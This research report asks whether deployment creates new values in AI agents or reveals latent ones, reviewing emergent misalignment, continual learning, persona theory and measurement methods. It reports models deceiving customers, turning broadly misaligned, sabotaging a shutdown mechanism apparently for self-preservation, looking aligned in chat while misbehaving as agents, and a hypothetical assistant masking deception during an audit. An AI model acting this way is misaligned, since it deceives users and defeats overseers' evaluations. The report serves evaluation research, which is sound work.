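# Experiments to tell whether deployment changes an AI's values or reveals dispositions it already had

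## Background: how an AI's values might shift after release

Experiments can study an AI system's values only as stable tendencies in its choices, such as whether it tells the truth when lying would be advantageous, or whose interests it puts first. Developers shape these tendencies in training and test them before release. Many systems now carry memories from one task to the next, and researchers are working on systems that keep learning while people use them. Such a system could come to act on values other than the ones its developer tested. Researchers explain this possibility in two ways. Experience in use could give the system new values, or it could bring out a character that the system already had from training.

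Suppose a company uses an AI assistant with long-term memory to sell electronics. At release, the assistant describes products accurately, even when that loses a sale. It keeps notes on its customers and on which pitches worked. Six months later, it tells customers that a speaker is waterproof when it isn't. The company's sales records could fit either of two explanations. Perhaps thousands of small rewards for persuasion produced a willingness to deceive that the released model lacked (a created disposition). Or perhaps the model was already willing to deceive at release, and the sales job was the first setting with enough pressure to bring that out (a latent disposition).

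### What can change in a released model

Today's AI assistants run on large language models, neural networks that take in text and compute how likely each possible next word is. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of books, web pages, forum threads and code. In post-training, the developer uses conversations between a user and an assistant to adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful.

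Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B, and the model computes with W + BA. If W is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that ordinary fine-tuning would change. Removing the correction restores the earlier model exactly, which is convenient for experiments.

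A model can also behave differently with no change to its weights. It responds to whatever is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, so a long conversation can steer its replies until the conversation ends. An agent, meaning a model inside software that lets it take actions such as editing files or sending email, often has a memory as well. In the simplest kind, the agent writes text notes, and the software later puts the relevant ones back into the context window. Deleting the notes leaves the starting model, meaning the trained model before any of these influences. Developers can instead store experience in the weights by fine-tuning the model on it from time to time. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, treat learning in context, in an external store and in the weights as three levels of learning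 after release. People already use the first two widely, while updating weights after release is still mostly a research topic.

Text memory alone can substantially change an agent's behavior. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stored notes about a personality trait, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them professional tasks where the trait should not have mattered. Across eight models, the rate of degraded tool settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes. Misapplying a note about cost is still far from adopting new values, however. Weight updates raise a further concern because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, later learning overwrites the same weights that hold a model's training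 to refuse harmful requests.

### The case that deployment changes values

The fullest argument that deployment could change an AI's values is in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. They define continual learning as persistent updates to an agent during deployment, whether to its weights, its memory or the software around it. They consider current models very weak at it, so their argument is mostly about future systems. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's goals could change.

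The most straightforward way an AI's values might shift after release is through training on the job. During post-training, a developer can remove examples that reward bad conduct, but an agent that keeps learning at work learns whatever the work rewards, which may include bad conduct. Subramani and colleagues compare this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and how people who sell or negotiate often get better at manipulating others. They also point to an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI authorship.

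In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing sales pitches for products from Amazon listings. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the pitches, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the winners with LoRA. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. A GPT-4o judge then checked whether pitches misrepresented the product. The share that did rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent for Qwen with the first method, and from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent for Llama with the second. El and Zou report the Llama result as a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, which is correct as a relative increase and amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand.

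Qwen's results also fit the incentive explanation poorly. Its misrepresentation rose the most, but its sales barely improved, with its win rate against its untrained version rising by about half a percentage point at best. The experiment can't show whether training taught the models to deceive or made an existing behavior more frequent, because both models occasionally misrepresented products before training, and they had written the winning pitches they were trained on.

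An AI's values might also shift through reflection. An agent on an open-ended task has to judge whether its subgoals are worth pursuing, and it may come to question its larger goals too, for instance when helpfulness conflicts with honesty or when no instructions cover its situation. This can lead to what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which the agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person goes through the same process when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. The sales assistant might conclude that honesty mattered only because it satisfied customers, and abandon it wherever a pleasant falsehood would satisfy them more. Not all such revisions would be bad, since concern for animals can develop in the same way. A chatbot's reflections used to disappear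 when the chat ended, but an agent with memory can write down its conclusions and start from them the next day.

Values could also spread between instances, the separate running copies of a model, through a shared memory bank or shared weight updates. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence should spread better than other values, because an instance that has it has a reason to make later instances want the same thing. Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 because it lacked clear examples. A later Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, offers one, the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. A stray trait did become common during deployment in that case, but this falls short of what Mallen's argument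 predicts, since the trait could have spread without any instance wanting influence.

The three pathways could compound. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a principle by reflecting on it, and pass that principle on.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider a more general claim that doesn't depend on any particular incentive. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if those modifications select for alignment by some fixed and unreliable measure. They illustrate it with Agent-0, an imaginary system whose memory grows over months of research. Agent-0 sometimes thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values, and sometimes finds that its attitude to something like democracy has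 shifted but can't tell why. Developers correct the drift they detect, but undetected drift accumulates.

The reasoning borrows from thermodynamics. An aligned system is in a highly specific state, like a warm pot in a cold room, and random changes tend to lead out of specific states. Clymer and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves, which is that misalignment well enough hidden to survive correction is a highly specific state too. To get round it the hypothesis needs three more assumptions:

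- Among systems that perform equally well, covertly misaligned settings of the weights vastly outnumber aligned ones.
- A path connects the two regions along which performance does not suffer.
- Long training tends to end in the larger region, wherever it began.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no test of any of these. In their toy simulation of 10,000 agents, alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection kept removing the agents that drifted fastest. How fast it fell depended heavily on how many slow-drifting agents the population started with. They also ran a small experiment with real models, fine-tuning them on ordinary instruction-following data and then giving them dilemmas between obeying the law and self-preservation. Llama-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which the hypothesis does not predict. They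 think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents, though it might fit more capable ones. Most of the misalignment Clymer had seen looked like characters from the pretraining data, or like behaviour that training had directly rewarded.

### The case that the disposition was already there

The rival view is based entirely on characters from the pretraining data. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a February post on the alignment blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires some model of the person speaking. Pretraining therefore teaches a language model to simulate a vast range of personas, or characters with traits that tend to appear together. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example that trains the model to give a certain reply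 also makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

Researchers found an internal feature in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning, and they could strengthen or suppress the harmful behaviour by turning the feature up or down. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, so the fine-tuning seems to have steered the model towards something it already represented. Other researchers found an axis in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The axis exists before post-training, and certain conversations, including emotional ones, push a model away from the Assistant end. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) similarly argues that post-training mainly changes the style of responses and leaves a mixture of dispositions from pretraining largely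 intact. If so, a new work setting could shift a model's values without anyone telling it to play a role.

On this theory, six months of rewarded salesmanship would be evidence that the Assistant is a pushy salesman, a type that appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. This extends the theory beyond its original purpose, since Marks and colleagues did not write it to explain drift in deployment and do not discuss long-term memory. They are also unsure how complete the theory is. Post-training might give the underlying model goals that belong to no character, and the theory might fit less well as post-training grows in scale.

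The cited evidence is mixed on whether later training can add anything new. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. But small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. Chess skill is not a value, but this result makes it harder to rule out in principle that later training can create new dispositions.

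### Emergent misalignment as a stand-in for deployment

An experiment that relies on six months of real use is slow and messy, so much of the evidence in this dispute comes from a quicker substitute, emergent misalignment. This is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In work reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

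The finding is important because of its controls. In one, Betley and colleagues paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure answers unchanged but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment, so insecure code was not enough by itself to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the code implied about its writer, since someone who gives a teacher a flawed example need not mean any harm.

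In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and again saw almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When they put similar classroom wording around those questions, 7.1 per cent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the classroom wording, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3 per cent). In GPT-4.1, at least, the teaching framing seems to have confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts without fully preventing it.

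Emergent misalignment can be used as evidence for either view. The misbehaviour appears only after the exposure and depends on its content, as it should if the exposure created the disposition. Yet Marks and colleagues cite it as evidence that the disposition already existed. They argue that if training on one narrow kind of bad conduct brings out a broadly villainous character, that character was probably available beforehand. The experiments are also an imperfect model of deployment, because the researchers changed the models' weights by training them intensively on one kind of bad conduct. A working assistant has far more mixed experience, and at present it keeps most of what it remembers as text rather than in its weights.

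### Whether audits before release could be enough

Developers rely on pre-release audits, which can put a model through thousands of test scenarios. If misconduct after release comes from latent dispositions, better audits could in principle catch it, because those dispositions are already present in the model being audited. Auditors would still have to reproduce the conditions that trigger them. Redwood Research warns that this may be difficult, since a model might consider drastic strategies only once it is clearly operating in the real world, with more computing power and more freedom to act than any test offers.

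If deployment creates the disposition, even a perfect audit of the starting model could find nothing, so auditors would also have to test the deployment or an imitation of it. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes that put a system through long simulated histories and pause its learning at intervals to measure how it has changed. Mallen, in the earlier Redwood Research post, doubts that an imitation can be realistic enough. A developer might fabricate a memory bank as large as a real one, but not the months of cause and effect that determined which memories stayed in it. The remaining options are to repeat the audits throughout deployment, which is expensive, or to limit what an agent carries forward, for instance by periodically deleting its memory or restoring an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the system).

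## What it means for a disposition to be latent or newly created

Testing whether the sales assistant learned to deceive or was ready to deceive all along requires specifying a model, a history and a new situation. Let B(m, h, x) be how often model m, after history h, gives the value-relevant response in situation x. For the assistant, h is six months of selling electronics, x is a customer asking whether a speaker can go in the shower, and B is the share of runs in which the assistant wrongly says yes. The situation has to be new because an assistant that repeats a lie from its sales history may only be copying it.

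A high B after the sales job shows little by itself. Any six months of work would fill the assistant's memory and give it practice with customers. Experimenters therefore need a placebo history, h₀, which matches the real one in length and form but leaves out the content under test. Here it could be six months of similar conversations in which making a sale earned no reward. The effect of the history is then

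E(m, h, x) = B(m, h, x) − B(m, h₀, x).

Suppose an experimenter puts two models through both histories and gets these invented rates of deception:

| | Placebo history | Sales history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Model Q | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Average | 2% | 18% | 10% |

The sales history has an effect of 28 points on P and 4 points on Q. Its main effect, meaning its effect averaged over the models, is 16 points (18 minus 2). The main effect of the model, meaning the difference between P and Q averaged over the histories, is 12 points. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of the history depends on the model, is 24 points (28 minus 4).

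P and Q behaved identically under the placebo, and the same sales job made only P much more deceptive. This interaction could reflect a latent disposition in P, but P may simply learn faster from feedback, whatever the feedback rewards. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If deception rises from 1 to 2 per cent in one model and from 10 to 20 per cent in another, the increases differ by nine percentage points, but both rates have doubled. The main effect of the history is no easier to interpret. A history that shifts every model equally may have taught them all the same thing, or it may have triggered a disposition they all picked up from similar pretraining data.

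### Why the latent view needs commitments in advance

The latent view can't be wrong if a disposition counts as latent whenever it was already true on release day that the assistant would later show it. Anything the assistant does after six months in sales meets that definition. An assistant that learned the shop's new returns policy during those months would have had a latent disposition to know it.

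Philosophers ran into the same problem with innate ideas. *The Idea of Innateness* (Stich 2011, first published in 1975) starts from Descartes's comparison between innate ideas and diseases such as gout, which run in families although no infant shows the symptoms. On this model, a belief is innate if a person would come to hold it in the normal course of events. But children normally come to believe that water quenches thirst, so that belief would count as innate. If "normal" covers every physically possible upbringing, probably no belief is innate.

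Some cases fall between innate disease and susceptibility. A person who falls ill only after swallowing an unusual chemical has a susceptibility, not an innate disease. Stich asks what to say if the chemical occurs naturally in the drinking water of the person's town, and finds no clear answer. An assistant that becomes deceptive under sales pressure is much like someone in that town. Calling its deceptiveness latent assumes that sales pressure is a normal part of an assistant's work, and no measurement of the model can settle whether it is.

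Asking what the experience contributed is more useful. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates gets an enslaved boy to solve a problem by questioning him, and insists that he has taught the boy nothing. On one reading, the questions worked like the switch on a tape recorder, starting something whose content was already there. Khalidi (2007) turns this into a test in *Innate Cognitive Capacities*. A capacity is innate if it would appear on input that contains little information compared with the capacity itself. Birds raised in isolation that still sing their species' song pass this test. If they had heard adults sing, the result would be undetermined, and if they failed to sing even then, the song would not be innate. In an earlier paper, Khalidi asked why anyone should avoid the word "teaching" once the prompting becomes explicit enough.

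By this standard, emergent misalignment looks more like triggering than teaching, because insecure code contains no praise of Nazis. El and Zou's sales experiment is undetermined, since some of the winning pitches probably misrepresented the product already. The standard rests on judgement. Khalidi doubts that information theory can measure how poor an input is, and relies on researchers to choose suitable conditions.

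How common a trait is doesn't reliably show whether it is innate. A talent for chess may be innate but need exposure to chess before it appears, while almost everyone holds the belief about water, but they learn it. So a disposition that stays hidden through a thousand audits could be latent, and one that appears after every history could be newly learned each time.

To make the latent view testable, its supporters have to commit themselves before the exposure. They need to:

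- name the trait, for example "misleads people when it pays", which is much more specific than "has a bad side";
- choose a measurement on the starting model that predicts which models will develop the trait, and how strongly;
- predict that triggers with unrelated content will bring out the same profile, meaning the same pattern of B across many situations.

Suppose the sales job led model P to lie to customers, flatter its managers and hide its mistakes. If the cause was a latent trait, fine-tuning P on insecure code should bring out roughly the same combination of behaviors. If each trigger produces a different combination, or if the measurement predicts nothing, the latent explanation fails for that trait. Committing to these tests is especially important for the persona selection model, because a large enough set of characters from pretraining will include one that fits whatever outcome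 occurs.

The created view also becomes untestable if every difference from the placebo counts as creation. Its supporters should predict that the profile will follow the content of the history. A job that rewards inventing shortages should produce an assistant that invents shortages, and one that rewards flattery should produce an assistant that flatters. Different histories should also give copies of one model different profiles. If they all produce the same profile, that would be evidence against the created view.

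### When a test changes or hides the disposition

Measuring a starting model's dispositions is difficult because the test can change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest definition, that a thing has a disposition if it would give a particular response to a particular stimulus. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample, an imaginary device called the electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. The wire meets the definition of a live wire because it would carry current if a conductor touched it, but it is dead until then. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead on contact. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if testing for it would remove it, and they call the lack of a disposition finkish if testing would create the disposition.

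An audit could affect an agent with memory in the same way. Suppose the sales assistant is willing to mislead customers. When an auditor asks it about honesty in sales, it writes itself a note to check every claim against the manual, then answers the remaining questions truthfully. The auditor wrongly concludes that it was honest all along. A less careful auditor might ask what a ruthless salesperson would say, and the assistant might then write notes that make it more deceptive than it was before the audit.

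David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replied to Martin with a more careful conditional. He held that a thing has a disposition if it already has some intrinsic property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the property lasted long enough. The live wire on the reversed device is disposed to conduct, since it would conduct if it stayed as it was, but the dead wire is not, because the device would have to supply the property that causes conduction. Applying this to an AI agent means putting each test question to a fresh copy of the checkpoint, with memory writing and weight updates switched off.

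This remedy has a limit, which Lewis noticed in the case of glass. If nothing intrinsic to a glass changed when a hammer hit it, the glass would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Similarly, an auditor can't freeze the context window, because the test question has to go into it. So a long, leading test can still produce the behaviour within a single conversation.

Lewis also describes a glass that loses one basis for its fragility when struck and gains another in time to break. The glass breaks as expected, but the fragility it had before is not the cause. Similarly, an assistant might overstate a product's features at release because it is careless with facts, and six months later because overstating them increases sales. B could be the same both times even though the disposition behind it had changed.

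A masked disposition is still present, but something else blocks its effects. Packing material can stop a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Similarly, a filter that deletes unsupported product claims can mask an assistant's disposition to deceive. If the assistant moves to a shop without the filter, its false claims reach customers for the first time, and the move appears to have made it deceptive.

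Lewis suspected that masking raised only a question of how to word the disposition, since one can say that the packed glass is disposed to break if hit without its packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fits badly with his own principle that intrinsic duplicates share their dispositions, because an identical glass without packing is plainly disposed to break when hit. Experimenters can leave this unsettled if they include the filter in the description of x, measure B with and without it, and use the same filter in the real and placebo histories.

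Tests for a disposition can also give false positives. Lewis imagines a man who hates styrofoam and tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish breaks, but not because it was fragile. Similarly, an assistant would make a false claim without being deceptive if its catalogue wrongly listed the speaker as waterproof.

A disposition can also fail to appear for no special reason, which is why B is a rate. *Minkish dispositions* argues that things commonly have dispositions they might not display even when the right stimulus arrives, and that such cases refute Lewis's account as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose defining a disposition by the proportion of relevant cases in which a thing would respond, so one thing can be more disposed to do something than another. Averaging B over a wide range of situations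 estimates that proportion.

### Context, stored state and weights

A history can affect a model's behavior through the context window, a stored state such as a file of notes, or the weights. Starting a new conversation clears the context and deleting the notes clears the stored state, but a change to the weights survives both.

Context alone can greatly change what a model says it believes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them discuss the topic with another model, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases after a debate, and in 72.7 per cent after the other model tried to persuade it with information. Its choices of action, which the researchers judged mostly from the tools it picked, changed in 40.6 per cent of cases after a debate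 and 43.3 per cent after persuasion. Reading had a weaker influence, and the largest shift it produced was 27.2 per cent, for Grok 4 on political questions after long texts by or about political figures.

Geng and colleagues define a shift as the change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where y is the answer, c is the accumulated context and ∅ means no context. In this report's notation, they compare h with an empty history. The percentages could therefore include changes that any long conversation would have caused and answers that flipped by chance.

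GPT-5's values changed in these conversations if values are simply patterns in what a model produces. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values in roughly this way, as behavioural traits that a model can express in its output, and identifies them by having another model label the values in a conversation. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a much stricter standard, under which a value should influence planning and action even when superficial details of the situation change, persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit with the system's other commitments. An instruction that another prompt could replace does not qualify, and neither does a file of past events unless those events lastingly change how the system evaluates things. Zare proposes checking whether an agent distinguishes events it caused from events it only read about, and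 whether it revises its commitments without being told to.

People also disagree about what has the values. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates. One is the model itself, which is fixed by its architecture and weights and doesn't change during a conversation. If values belong to the model, a conversation can only reveal them. Another is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. The instance changes as the conversation goes on, so its values could change too. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues for an entity tied to a thread of conversational memory, which could persist even if the provider switched models halfway through.

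The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates because he thinks too little connects one step of a model's computation with the next for any lasting individual to exist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the connection is much richer than the written transcript. After about a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama 3 70B predicts the next one using 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good reason to think that conversations have internal continuity, but it helps less with the sales assistant, which works across thousands of conversations. On a strict reading of the virtual instance view, each conversation is a new individual, so yesterday's notes would shape the values of a new individual rather than change those of an existing one.

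*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives stronger grounds for counting stored notes as values. It discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each of which keeps a memory file in plain English. It argues that the best candidate for such an agent's desire is a sentence in that file stating what the agent desires. One agent, whose initial goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. On this account, editing the sentence that states an agent's desire changes what the agent wants.

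Lewis requires dispositions to rest on intrinsic properties, which helps explain the disagreement. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Similarly, a notes file is external to the model, so deleting it takes nothing away from the model. But if "agent" means the model together with its memory, the file is part of the agent. People who disagree about whether the notes changed "its" values may therefore agree on every measurement. Experimenters can avoid much of the confusion by saying which system they are studying and whether the effect survives a new conversation or the deletion of the notes.

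### Mixed cases

Many real changes could combine both explanations. A disposition is mixed if part of it was present in the starting model and the content of the history strengthened that part, redirected it or combined it with something else. Birdsong is a similar case. Khalidi notes that songbirds raised in acoustic isolation may sing abnormally yet keep features typical of their species, such as the number of notes in a song. Stich makes a similar point that most beliefs about the world go beyond the evidence for them, so if the mind's contribution counts as innate, the useful question is how much of each belief is innate.

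Lewis concludes that a glass with half of what it takes to break is not fragile before a blow if the blow itself would supply the other half. By the same reasoning, an assistant that flatters people but has no tendency to lie for a sale is not yet a deceptive salesperson, even if six months of work would make it one. This case is mixed because the flattery helps explain the later deception, but the deception itself was not latent.

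Strengthening a disposition is harder to tell apart from triggering one, since both raise B. A trigger brings out a disposition at the strength it already had. If no short prompt gets the starting model to deceive in more than 10 per cent of test situations, but it deceives in 40 per cent after the sales history, the history has probably strengthened a disposition or added a new one. This conclusion is provisional because nobody can try every prompt.

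One way to estimate the two contributions is to write the effect across many situations as

E(m, h, x) ≈ a·L(m, x) + b·C(h, x).

L is the pattern that measurements on the starting model predicted, and C is the pattern expected from the content of the history alone. Researchers fix both before the exposure, then estimate their weights, a and b, from the results. If a is large and b is close to zero, the disposition looks latent, and the reverse suggests it was newly created. If both are large, the case is mixed. When experience recombines existing traits, the result may fit neither pattern, so a large remainder may be a sign of recombination.

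The method needs L and C to differ. If the suspected latent trait is pushy salesmanship and the history is a sales job, the two patterns are almost the same, and no amount of data will separate a from b. A history of tutoring in which flattery was rewarded would be more informative.

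## Measuring values before and after exposure

Every experiment to distinguish latent dispositions from created ones needs to measure B, the rate of a value-relevant response, before and after the exposure. Suppose the sales assistant's rate of false product claims rises from 3 to 10 per cent over six months. Garbled answers or a stricter scorer could produce the same increase, so researchers need to establish that the assistant has become more deceptive before they look for a cause.

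### Instruments

The easiest test to run is a forced-choice question. The experimenter describes a customer asking whether a speaker can be used in the shower, offers an honest and a dishonest reply, and records which one the model picks. This needs no scorer, and asking again with the options swapped corrects for any preference for the first one. But the question shows the model an honest reply, which a real customer wouldn't do. The model may also act differently from how it answers. In the persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5's stated positions changed more often than its choices of action.

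Free answers, which the model writes in its own words, are closer to ordinary use. A second model, the judge, scores them. Much of the work on emergent misalignment uses a protocol from Betley and colleagues, in which the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. This method misses weak tendencies, because a disposition that shows in one answer in a thousand will rarely appear in a test of ordinary size.

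A log-probability margin can detect such tendencies. The experimenter writes or collects two answers to each question, one misaligned (a⁺) and one aligned (a⁻), and computes how likely the model is to produce each:

M = average over questions q of [log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)].

If the probability of the misaligned answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand while the other answer's probability stays the same, M rises by about 4.6, even though the model still almost never gives the misaligned answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used 195 such pairs, covering 75 questions, as the main measure of misalignment in a model with 14 billion weights.

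The margin, M, is sensitive, so it can rise for reasons that may have nothing to do with values, such as the aligned answer becoming less likely. Nadaf also found that the first training step on harmless chat data pushed the margin towards misalignment, slightly more directly than the first step on insecure code did. A rise in M is therefore weak evidence of a change in values unless it is compared with the change in M after a placebo history.

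Simulated tasks test what an agent does. An experimenter could give the assistant a mock shop with a stock list, a sales target and customers who ask awkward questions. Such tasks can reveal misconduct that chat tests miss. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks looked aligned in chat after further safety training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Working out why an agent did something is difficult. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

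Internal probes measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than its behaviour. Researchers can look for a persona direction, a direction in the activations along which a trait such as power-seeking grows stronger or weaker, and measure how far the exposure has moved the model along it. This requires access to the model's internals, and the direction may track something other than the trait it is named for. When Gupta and colleagues tried two published deception probes on honest material, the probes often gave false alarms on sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and translations of somebody else's lie.

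These instruments can give conflicting results for the same weights. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and then asked whether the model would take resources or powers that its task did not require. With three-quarters of the training answers harmful and step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model gave the aligned reply 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. An internal reading of power-seeking, also taken with reasoning off, had moved 71 per cent of the way to its value in a model trained only on harmful advice.

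In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the gap from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the answers the model gives without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the influence of its earlier safety training.

In the sales assistant's case, a change of settings could be mistaken for a change of values. If the shop turned reasoning off in month four to save money, a disposition left by the developer's training could appear for the first time and seem to come from the sales job. Experimenters should measure the assistant's values both before and after deployment, each time with reasoning on and again with it off.

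### Frozen copies and held-out situations

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that repeated evaluation of a continually learning system would become part of its training, so the system might learn to pass evaluations without becoming safer. The fresh copies used to guard against finkish dispositions also solve this problem, as long as the checkpoint covers the whole agent, including its weights, notes and software settings. The experimenter discards each copy after asking it one question, and the original continues without learning from the tests.

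A test copy can't write to its memory, but it must still be able to read its notes, because the change may be in them. Testing a second set of copies with their notes removed then shows how much of the change depends on the notes.

It also helps to keep the starting model and test it again alongside the exposed one. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between servers. A team that measured the starting model in January and the exposed model in July could mistake such a difference for drift.

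Test situations must also be absent from the exposure, and they must differ from it in topic as well as wording. Nadaf excluded answers on the subject of the harmful training data, because a model trained to give reckless financial advice shows only a narrow fault when it gives that advice. In one experiment, this exclusion reduced the measured misalignment rate from 33.7 to 22.6 per cent. Similarly, the sales assistant's test should include situations that have little to do with selling, such as reporting its own mistakes to a manager.

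Researchers also need to test an effect with different questions from the ones they used to find it. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. He chose that trait for further study partly because the fall was so large, wrote new questions, and found a fall of 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because choosing the largest effect tends to favor results that chance has inflated.

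### Errors that can pass for a change in values

A judge can mistake a loss of coherence for misalignment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experimenter collects 1,000 answers from the sales assistant before the exposure and 1,000 after, and that the judge wrongly flags 30 per cent of garbled answers as misaligned.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 950 | 700 |
| Misaligned answers among them | 19 | 14 |
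| Incoherent answers | 50 | 300 |
| Flagged as misaligned among them | 15 | 90 |
| Flagged share of all answers | 3.4% | 10.4% |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The misalignment rate seems to have tripled, but the whole rise comes from garbled text. Among coherent answers the rate has not changed.

The denominator also matters. Dividing the coherent misaligned answers by all 1,000 gives 1.9 per cent before and 1.4 per cent after, which wrongly looks like an improvement. Nadaf saw an extreme case after adding a misalignment-related pattern to a model's activations. At one strength, 98.1 per cent of answers were coherent and the misalignment rate was 45.4 per cent. At a higher strength, only 4.7 per cent were coherent and the misalignment rate fell to 5.4 per cent, but 87.4 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned.

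Excluding incoherent answers can also hide a real change. If the assistant gives incoherent answers mostly to questions that tempt it to lie, the remaining 700 answers will be mostly to easy questions. Dropping answers that the judge labels as refusals, as Dubiński and colleagues do, raises the same problem. The safest course is to report every category and compare the same questions before and after exposure. A separate test of general ability shows whether the exposure damaged the model. Such damage is harder to handle when researchers compare different models, but it may not occur in ordinary fine-tuning. In Nadaf's main experiments, every answer from the fine-tuned models passed the coherence threshold.

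How answers are scored can also make a large difference. Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers with different judge models and cut-off rules, and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Nadaf's results suggest how a small change in the cut-off rule could have such an effect. In one set of 2,100 answers, his judge used only ten different alignment scores, and more than four-fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30, so the rate depended heavily on which of those two scores the judge gave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests for this problem by varying both the alignment and coherence cut-offs and checking whether the ranking of models stays the same.

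Kaplan, however, found that the judge added little noise. Scoring the same 600 replies twice gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. These results are compatible, because a judge can be consistent and still be too strict. Using one judge for both measurements cancels a constant bias, which makes before-and-after comparisons safer than comparisons between studies.

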